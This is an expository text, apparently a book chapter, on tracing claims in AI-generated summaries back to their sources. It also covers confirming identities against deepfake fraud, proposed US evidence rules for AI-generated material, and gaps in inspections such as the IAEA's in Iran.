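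Apple's AI summaries of news notifications lost qualifiers in a single step. In late 2024, iPhones began condensing several alerts from one app into a line or two under the publisher's name. One summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Another, under the BBC's name, wrongly reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

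A chatbot can also merge facts from different stories or times. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a ChatGPT answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court had overturned after 38 years. In the answer, the police reopened their investigation after the ruling. According to the BBC article it cited, they reopened it earlier, while the appeal was under way, so the answer was unfair to the police even though both events were real.

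Other answers relied on outdated information. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. It also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and reported similar problems in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Some answers presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

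Sometimes the cited page contradicts the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example from an AI-written investment report, which stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page cited in the report lists the closing date as 3 November.

The cited page may also be AI-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI text, which flagged about 16% of them. The detector can be wrong, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but such a page puts another rewrite between the reader and the original witness or measurement.

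### What the EBU and BBC found, and what has changed since

For the 2025 study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used 30 common questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and asked each chatbot to use reporting from the journalist's own organisation where possible. They rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added opinions that were not in the source.

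The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

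The press release shows how easily people drop qualifiers too. Its title, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), continues with "45% of the time", but that figure includes answers that gave no source, or the wrong source for a true statement. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy errors is a better measure of how often the answers got the news wrong.

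The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting probably made the sourcing results worse. Gemini often credited the named broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction may have caused this. The evaluators also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, but they could point to the specific passages that were wrong, and their examples are hard to dispute.

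The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. The share of its own answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU planned to continue the research, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

A different, more recent test gave more favourable results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues spent two weeks in February 2026 asking six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports in six languages. Four scored above 90%, and the best reached 95.6%. In a one-day comparison, scores fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, which is closer to how people use them.

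More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right article. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot used the figure of 10 to 12% from English-language sources. Such an answer can match its source and still be wrong about the report in question. Dropped or misapplied qualifiers caused only 1.5% of errors, but the questions were multiple-choice and each asked about one detail, so chatbots had little opportunity to drop qualifiers.

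### Whether the cited page supports the claim

In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google that September and checked the AI Overviews it returned. The cited pages supported only an estimated 57% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

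*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested longer research reports by 14 AI models. Nearly all the links from leading models worked, and most led to a page on the right subject, but the page often did not support the specific claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from another benchmark.

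| Measurement | Material | Share that the cited page supported |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's health overviews | 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 leading models | 39% to 77% |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | AI-written investment reports | 80% to 90% |
| Benchmark quoted in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Reports by commercial research tools | 78% to 94% |

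The studies used different material and rules, so their figures can't be used to rank the products. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so they may have counted some sentences as unsupported when the citation was never meant to cover them. But readers often can't tell which sentences a citation covers either.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on AI models' searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources is therefore a poor reason to trust a report.

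Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step where such errors begin. Research tools often divide the work among AI agents that search, take notes and write the final text, and information can be distorted as it passes between them. In one tool, agents that summarised a single page made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. In another, agents that summarised several pages at once made mistakes in 62%, though that figure includes missing citations and the two tools used different models. Telling the writing agent not to use uncited information, and giving it passages from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of claims with proper support by 5 percentage points.

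A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. A good citation mainly lets readers check a claim quickly, without having to find the evidence themselves.

### When a summary is better than the alternative

Many people would misread the original or never open it. Markowitz (2024, *PNAS Nexus*) found that people understood scientific papers better after reading simple GPT-4 summaries than after reading the lay summaries published with the papers. Guidroz and colleagues (2025), at Google, gave 4,563 people either a difficult text or an AI-simplified version. Readers of the simplified version answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly, and 14.6 points more when the text was medical research. Google has a commercial interest in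 this result, but the study tested comprehension rather than relying on readers' opinions.

Chatbots can also correct a reader's mistaken assumption. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, when it was Russia that had shelled it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

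That advantage may be limited to well-known falsehoods. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false detail to questions about the news, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70%. Reporters had probably already debunked the propaganda, but nobody had written an article correcting a detail the researchers had just made up.

The safest way to use an AI summary is to give the AI one document and keep that document open, so the reader can check a doubtful sentence against it in seconds.

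### The tracing procedure

When a decision depends on a summary, someone should trace its claims:

1. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false separately. Treat every number, date and quotation as its own claim, as well as words such as "because" and "after".
2. Open the cited page and find the passage. Compare the wording, including any "may" or "proposed", and check when the page was published.
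3. If the page took the claim from somewhere else, go to that source, and continue until you reach the first one.
4. Ask who saw or measured it, when, and how. A police spokesperson who describes a crash has usually read an officer's report, so the officer is closer to the event.
5. Mark each claim as traced, altered, unsupported, or ending in another summary.
6. Contact the witness or examine the measurement for any claim that would change the decision.

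A claim that doesn't appear on the cited page may still have support elsewhere, so it helps to search before rejecting it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots often make claims supported by pages they found but did not cite. Ten articles that repeat one news agency's report count as one source. The EBU and BBC also publish a toolkit whose list of error types can serve as a checklist for the second and third steps.

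Software can help with the early steps by finding passages and comparing wording. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. An institution that buys an automatic citation checker should therefore expect to do the fourth and sixth steps itself.

One answer in the EBU and BBC study is suitable for practice. In May 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, and the table traces four claims from Perplexity's answer.

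| Claim in the answer | Result of tracing | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' pay could fall from about £40,000 to £32,000 | The BBC's evaluator marked no error. The first source would be the council's written offer, which someone could compare with payslips | Not yet traced |
| The union called this an "assault on wages and working conditions" | The words are not in the cited articles, and the evaluator could not find them elsewhere | Unsupported |
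| Sharon Graham, the union's leader, said members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" | The cited article quotes Graham as saying they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" | Altered |
| A council spokesperson said it had "taken measures to support" affected employees | The words are not in the cited article, and the evaluator could not find them elsewhere | Unsupported |

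Two of the three quotations appear to be invented, although the answer listed sources and the BBC had covered the strike. The answer kept Graham's meaning, but anyone who repeated the quotation would be misquoting Graham. Even the correct quotation shows only that Graham said the cuts could reach £8,000. Checking that figure requires reading the offer and the payslips.

In an answer to Radio France, Gemini stated that an arm gesture by Elon Musk was part of his appeals to extremist communities, and credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader without a subscription therefore can't trace the claim past Wikipedia's summary to find out who made it. Anyone can watch video of the gesture, but the video can't show what Musk meant by it.

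### How many claims to check

An institution that publishes thousands of summaries can't trace every claim, so it has to check a sample. Suppose it draws 100 claims at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. An error rate of 3% is therefore only just outside what the sample allows at 95% confidence. In general, the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* correct claims follows from

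(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a checker needs 299 claims without an error, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. A single error among 100 claims raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%. Audits of paper ballots use related reasoning.

If each claim in an AI summary has a 3% chance of being wrong and errors occur independently, 31% of summaries with 12 claims will contain at least one error.

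The calculation also assumes that the checkers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 3.7%. One way to measure their catch rate is to plant a few known errors among the claims and count how many they find. The claims should come from many summaries, because one bad source can spoil every claim in a summary. The checkers must not replace difficult claims with easier ones, and they should draw a new sample whenever the supplier changes the AI model.

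### AI-drafted police reports and the record behind them

A summary can't be traced if nobody kept the original source, which matters most when the summary can help send someone to prison. In 2024 the police body camera maker Axon launched Draft One, which uses a language model to draft police reports from the camera's audio. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Because the software worked from audio, the report would omit any gesture or weapon that nobody mentioned aloud unless the officer added it.

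The audio also contains sounds unrelated to the incident. In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report-writing software when it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any officer would notice that mistake, but a line from a television crime drama might fit into a report well enough to go unnoticed.

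The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, did not save its original drafts. Axon designed it this way partly so that police and prosecutors wouldn't have to disclose them. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer can't tell whether the software or the officer introduced a false statement in a signed report, so an officer challenged in court can blame the software without anyone being able to check.

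California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police who use AI to write a report to say so on each page, and the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the facts. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. Utah's 2025 law also requires a disclosure and the officer's certification of accuracy, but it doesn't require the agency to keep the draft.

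A saved draft lets a lawyer separate the software's words from the officer's, but only the recording can show whether either was right. California's guidance on body cameras recommends keeping footage of an arrest for at least two years and other footage for at least 60 days. The report and its draft may be kept much longer, so an agency can keep the footage for as long as the report that relies on it. It can also store a hash of the footage with the report so that anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed.

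The officer is also a witness, and reading a fluent draft can change what a witness remembers, a concern the American Civil Liberties Union raised in 2024. An officer can reduce the risk by recording a short account from memory before opening the draft. This adds time, and a randomised trial by Adams and colleagues (2024) at a New Hampshire police department found that AI drafting did not make report writing faster. The trial tested an early version of the software, so a department should time its own officers before assuming that AI drafts will save them work.

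## Confirming people and testimony in person

People who trace a claim to its source often end up calling the person who saw the event or took the measurement. Recognizing a voice used to be enough to confirm who was on the phone, and seeing a face on a video call seemed even more reliable. Software can now imitate both, so anyone who relies on a remote witness, colleague or customer needs another way to confirm who is speaking.

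### Live faces and voices that software supplies

In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, about a confidential payment. The worker suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the CFO and several colleagues. The worker made 15 transfers to the fraudsters, totaling $24 million according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* (2026), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

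The extra colleagues probably helped persuade the worker because they looked like independent witnesses, but the same fraudsters had faked them all. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance and that the figures on screen hardly interacted with the worker, so an unexpected question might have exposed them. Asking such questions is a weaker test now because software can change a person's face and voice during a live conversation.

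Sometimes the person on the call is real but uses someone else's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to resist fraud, revealed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

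Banks and other companies often check new customers remotely by asking them to photograph a passport and then film their own face. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) describes software that makes prepared photos and videos look like a live camera feed, so the checking app never receives the real camera's picture. A phone's attestation gives some protection but is not enough on its own, as Buchanan's forged Pixel pictures showed.

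### Five checks in rising order of cost

The easiest good check is to hang up and call back on a number from a record older than the request. A cloned voice doesn't help a fraudster who never receives the call. The check fails if the number came from the suspicious message, or if the fraudster changed the number in the company's records some weeks earlier. A company can make such a change harder to exploit by refusing to accept a new phone number and new bank details from the same supplier within a few weeks of each other. A fraudster may also persuade the phone company to move the real number to another phone.

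An agreed phrase takes a little more effort because two people have to choose it in advance, preferably face to face, and remember it. A question about a shared memory can serve the same purpose without preparation. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before. The caller hung up. The question would have failed as a check if the recommendation had been in an email account that the fraudster could read. A fraudster can also phone the person they plan to impersonate, ask for the agreed phrase under some pretext, and use it a minute later, so people should replace a phrase once they have used it.

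A physical security key is a small device that holds a secret key and signs a fresh random number each time a website sends one. With the toy keys from the first section, a site that sends 14 should get back 20. If it sends 26 the next time, the right answer is 5, so a thief who recorded the 20 can't reuse it. The signature also covers the website's address, so a fraudster who lures the owner to a lookalike site can't use it on the real one. But a valid signature only shows that someone has the device. The usual weak point is recovery. If a help desk registers a new key for anyone who claims to have lost the old one and looks right on a video call, an impostor who can fake the call can get a key to the owner's account.

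When two parties live far apart, the one who wants the check can have a trusted third party meet the other in person. A notary, embassy official or bank clerk compares the person's face with their papers and sends a signed statement. A forged passport or a careless or bribed clerk can defeat this check. A fraudster may also supply the notary, so the party that wants the check should choose one and get the phone number from a professional register. Most American states also let notaries meet people by video, which brings back the risk that the person on screen is faked.

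Meeting the person is the strongest check, especially for people who have met before. Strangers still have to rely on identity documents, and an impostor can bring good forgeries. A meeting also can't show that the person is acting freely or that they are right. Arup's real finance chief could have walked into the Hong Kong office and asked in good faith for a payment on a forged invoice, and somebody would have had to check the invoice to catch the forgery.

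### When a meeting is worth its cost

Suppose one payment request in 2,000 is fraudulent. A callback costs $5 and stops 90% of frauds, while a meeting costs $300 and stops 99%. For a payment of *L* dollars, the average cost of each check, including the frauds it misses, is

callback: 5 + (1/2,000) × 0.10 × *L*

meeting: 300 + (1/2,000) × 0.01 × *L*

A meeting costs as much as the extra fraud it prevents when 295 = 0.000045 × *L*, which gives about $6.6 million. Below that, the meeting costs more. By the same method, a callback is better than no check for any payment above about $11,000. If *p* is the share of requests that are fraudulent, the threshold for a meeting is 295 / (0.09 × *p*), so doubling that share halves the threshold.

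| Fraudulent requests | Callback better than no check above | Meeting better than callback above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $111,000 | $65.6 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $11,100 | $6.6 million |
| 1 in 200 | $1,110 | $656,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $111 | $65,600 |

The right row depends on the request as well as the company. Ordinary invoices from a long-standing supplier may belong in the first or second row. An urgent, secret request to pay a new account may belong in the last row, where a meeting is worthwhile even for $70,000. Large payments also attract fraudsters, so a company that estimates its fraud rate from all its invoices will probably set the threshold too high.

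Splitting a payment can defeat the rule. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about $1.6 million, and at a rate of one fraud in 2,000, a transfer of that size would not have justified a meeting. The $24 million total would have, because the average cost would be $420 with a meeting and $1,205 with a callback. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined value of all payments that result from one request.

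The result also depends on how well callbacks work. If staff often take the phone number from the suspicious message itself, so that callbacks stop only half of frauds, the threshold for a meeting drops from $6.6 million to $1.2 million. A company can measure this by sending its staff harmless fake requests and counting how many they catch.

### The return to in-person exams and interviews

Examiners and employers face a similar choice, but they also need to know whether the person on the screen is doing the work. In December 2025, the London-based Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) announced that it would allow remote exams only in exceptional circumstances from March 2026. It had introduced them during the pandemic. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards against them.

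The Law School Admission Council, which runs the entrance test for American law schools, announced in 2025 that most candidates would have to take the test at a centre from August 2026. It said the change was meant to make the test more secure, including against the theft of questions. It kept remote testing for people who need it for medical reasons or who would have extreme difficulty reaching a centre.

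Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person round of job interviews to make sure candidates had the fundamentals. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the consulting firm McKinsey was also asking its recruiters to meet candidates in person before making an offer. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates by the research firm Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them. People tend to under-report cheating, so the true share may be higher.

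A supervised room makes it much harder to consult a chatbot or swap places with a friend, though people can still use older methods of cheating, such as hidden earpieces and forged identity cards. An in-person interview also confirms only who attended it, so if the job is remote, someone else can do the work afterwards. To guard against this, an employer can have the new employee collect their work laptop in person from someone who was at the interview.

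### How a recording gets into court

American federal courts require little proof to admit a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. A witness usually provides that evidence. In the bridge example, the worker could testify to standing on the scaffold and filming the contractor's men as they plastered over the crack. The contractor's lawyer could then ask where the phone had been since, and why the worker had waited a month to mention the clip.

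Investigators can answer some of those questions from a custody record, which lists everyone who held the phone or file, when they held it, and what they did with it. An investigator who copies the clip can also note its hash, and Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches the original. But the custody record begins only when somebody takes charge of the file, so it can be complete and accurate even if the worker faked the clip before handing it over.

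Judges have adapted to new kinds of images before. When photographs and video were new, judges often required negatives or looked closely at timestamps, according to the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

English courts have been more trusting of computers. From 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's accounts had little chance of finding such evidence. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption.

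Fabricated recordings have already reached American courts. In California, Judge Victoria Kolakowski rejected a video in a housing dispute after noticing a witness's flat voice, fuzzy face and repeated twitches, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more worrying Texas case, in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing on the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it.

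### The proposed federal rule on deepfakes

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether an item of evidence was fabricated with generative AI (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the draft, the side that calls an item fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated this way. If that side succeeds, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

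The first step limits the liar's dividend, because a contractor could not force the worker to defend the clip just by calling it a deepfake. The committee also points to existing rules against vaguer attacks. In one case, an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in evidence.

The second step sets a higher standard than courts normally require. A witness who recognises the scene will usually not be enough, since an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists file metadata, custody documents and expert testimony among the ways to meet the standard. The worker could also produce the phone with the original file on it, or ask the court to consider what the inspector found under the plaster.

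The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested eight facts that could support a challenge at the first step. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a copy offered without the original file, and gaps in custody. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Relying mostly on other evidence makes sense if fakes keep getting better, but it could hurt honest people, because messaging apps and social networks routinely strip metadata. If a tenant kept only a forwarded copy of a video, it would show several of the warning signs even though the tenant had done nothing wrong.

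The best argument for waiting is that judges have seen few such disputes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, 15 of the 931 judges who replied (1.6%) said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it only once. Judges also already seem able to handle empty accusations, since a bare claim of "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. But the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes, and a Virginia judge has called such disputes a hotbed for fabricated images.

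*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) argues that courts could cope even if nobody could tell fakes from genuine recordings. Witnesses have always been able to lie, and courts respond by asking what each side had to gain and whether other evidence fits. This argument is persuasive for a case with two well-prepared sides, but less reassuring for a defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a convincing video, because then nobody tests the video.

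The law professor Rebecca Delfino would go further than the draft and have judges always decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies suggest that jurors can't detect deepfakes. The committee dismissed this "out of hand", as Delfino put it in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. The earlier tests of ordinary viewers suggest that judges may be no better than jurors at spotting a fake by eye, but judges can order a party to hand over the original file.

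Canada has so far relied mainly on existing law. The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to use authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination, and to reject claims of fakery that rest only on speculation (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In 2025, an Ontario court had already rejected unsupported claims that police body camera footage had been manipulated. Wilbur (2026) reported in November that Ontario had since begun drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

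### The proposed federal rule on machine output

A second proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everybody agrees a machine produced. Suppose a police technician runs a picture through face recognition software and testifies that the software matched it to the defendant. An expert who made that match would have to show under Rule 702 that the method was reliable. The technician only ran the software, so it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, and nobody can cross-examine the software. The published draft of Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's standard to such output.

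The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wanted action because they already saw the problem in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. The most common complaint was about the phrase "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a legal foundation, objected that the phrase, taken literally, covers any computer printout. The trial lawyers' association also called the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

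The committee's redraft from May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, but its definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A lawyer could argue that this includes a fairly simple spreadsheet. The redraft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as independent tests that found a low error rate. It also advises judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is close to the opposite of the English presumption.

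Critics disagree about how strict the rule should be. Always requiring an expert would keep out well-tested tools and price out poorer litigants. But LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Published error rates can show how often a system is wrong in general, but an expert is needed to judge whether poor lighting in a particular picture made an error more likely.

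Neither proposed Rule 901(c) nor proposed Rule 707 is in force. The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, when Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. Its parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Anyone preparing evidence now should still keep the original file and a custody record, since both help under the existing rules.

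### What live testimony adds

A witness in the courtroom is plainly a living person, has taken an oath, and has to answer questions that nobody could have scripted. In federal civil trials, Rule 43 allows testimony by video only for good reason in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. One sensible safeguard is to have a court officer or local lawyer in the room with the witness to check their identification and make sure nobody is feeding them answers.

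Seeing witnesses in person does little to show whether they are telling the truth. A 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Cross-examination helps mainly because it produces details that people can check against other sources.

A video deposition, in which a witness answers lawyers' questions before trial, also carries a new risk because it gives a forger long, clear footage of the witness's face and voice. Bloomberg Law's article on depositions recommends encrypted storage, logs of who opens the file, and a date for destroying it after the case. But if a forged version appears years later, the witness will want the original to disprove it. A court could keep one sealed copy and have everyone else delete theirs.

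### Who pays for checks in person

The calculation for payments counted only the company's costs. When an institution makes other people travel, most of the burden falls on them and doesn't appear in its accounts. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would stop verifying identity by telephone, so people who could not verify theirs online would have to visit an office. After protests from groups representing older and disabled people, it dropped this requirement for benefit claims in April. *Nextgov* reported in May that new fraud checks on more than 110,000 telephone claims had found two that were probably fraudulent.

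If each of 110,000 claimants had spent $40 on fares and lost wages to visit an office, the total would have been $4.4 million, or $2.2 million for each fraud the checks found. The checks may have missed some frauds, but the visits would have been worth that cost only if they had missed a great many. A better plan would reserve visits for risky changes, such as a new bank account for an existing pension, and use the telephone for the rest.

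Some disabled people have difficulty with these checks for reasons other than money. Someone who can't leave home can't attend a meeting, a deaf person may not be able to take a callback, and a person with memory loss may forget the agreed phrase. Remote identity checks that ask people to turn their head or follow a dot exclude people who can't. An institution should offer alternatives, but each one is also open to fraudsters, who will pick the weakest. The institution can avoid this by paying for an official to visit the person's home, which is as strict a check as an office visit.

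In-person rules also disadvantage candidates who live far from an exam centre. A trainee accountant who lives an hour away loses a morning, while one on a remote island may need a flight and a hotel. The ACCA and the Law School Admission Council both allow exceptions, but these will help only if candidates can get them without a long argument. Examiners could also send a supervisor to a local school or library, which costs them more than using a webcam but much less than it would cost every candidate to travel.

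People who need anonymity have the most to lose from a meeting. A worker who reports a dangerous bridge may fear dismissal, and someone hiding from a violent partner may not want to give any office their address. They can sometimes prove that they are the same person as before without revealing their identity. The worker could meet a reporter once, show a staff pass and hand over a public key. The reporter can then check the signature on each later message and publish the story without naming the worker. Readers still have to trust the reporter's judgement of the worker, who in turn relies on the reporter to keep their identity secret.

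## Keeping inspectors, instruments and paper records

A worker may see a contractor plaster over a crack by chance, but institutions also pay people to visit places on a schedule and record what is there, such as nuclear inspectors, price collectors and the staff who release weather balloons. When these visits stop, the published figures often continue because analysts fill the gaps with estimates. These estimates can be good, but they rely on earlier or neighbouring observations, so they are least reliable when something has changed. The harm from a gap depends partly on whether anyone can later find out what was missed.

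### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks a country's uranium much as an auditor checks a shop's stock:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, inspectors should find 90. If they weigh 88, they have to work out whether the missing 2 kilograms are a measurement error or someone took them. Between visits, cameras and numbered seals on containers give inspectors reason to think nothing has moved, so they don't have to weigh everything again.

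At the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, the agency can't fill in the last two terms, because Iran has not let inspectors return. When the bombing began, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Someone may have moved, buried or further enriched that uranium since then.

The agency knows even less about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its member states in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. Satellite images can show trucks at a tunnel entrance,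 but not what is inside the tunnel. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October that Iran had a legal obligation to grant access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).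 Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*).

Iran's fear is reasonable, since the war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on its nuclear facilities, and a list of surviving uranium stores would help anyone planning another attack. But a government with something to hide would give the same reason. Suppose a government hiding uranium would refuse inspectors with probability 0.95, and one that only fears bombs would refuse with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the refusal should hardly change anyone's mind. People who suspected Iran and people who trusted it can both keep their views, because neither group has a measurement that could prove it wrong.

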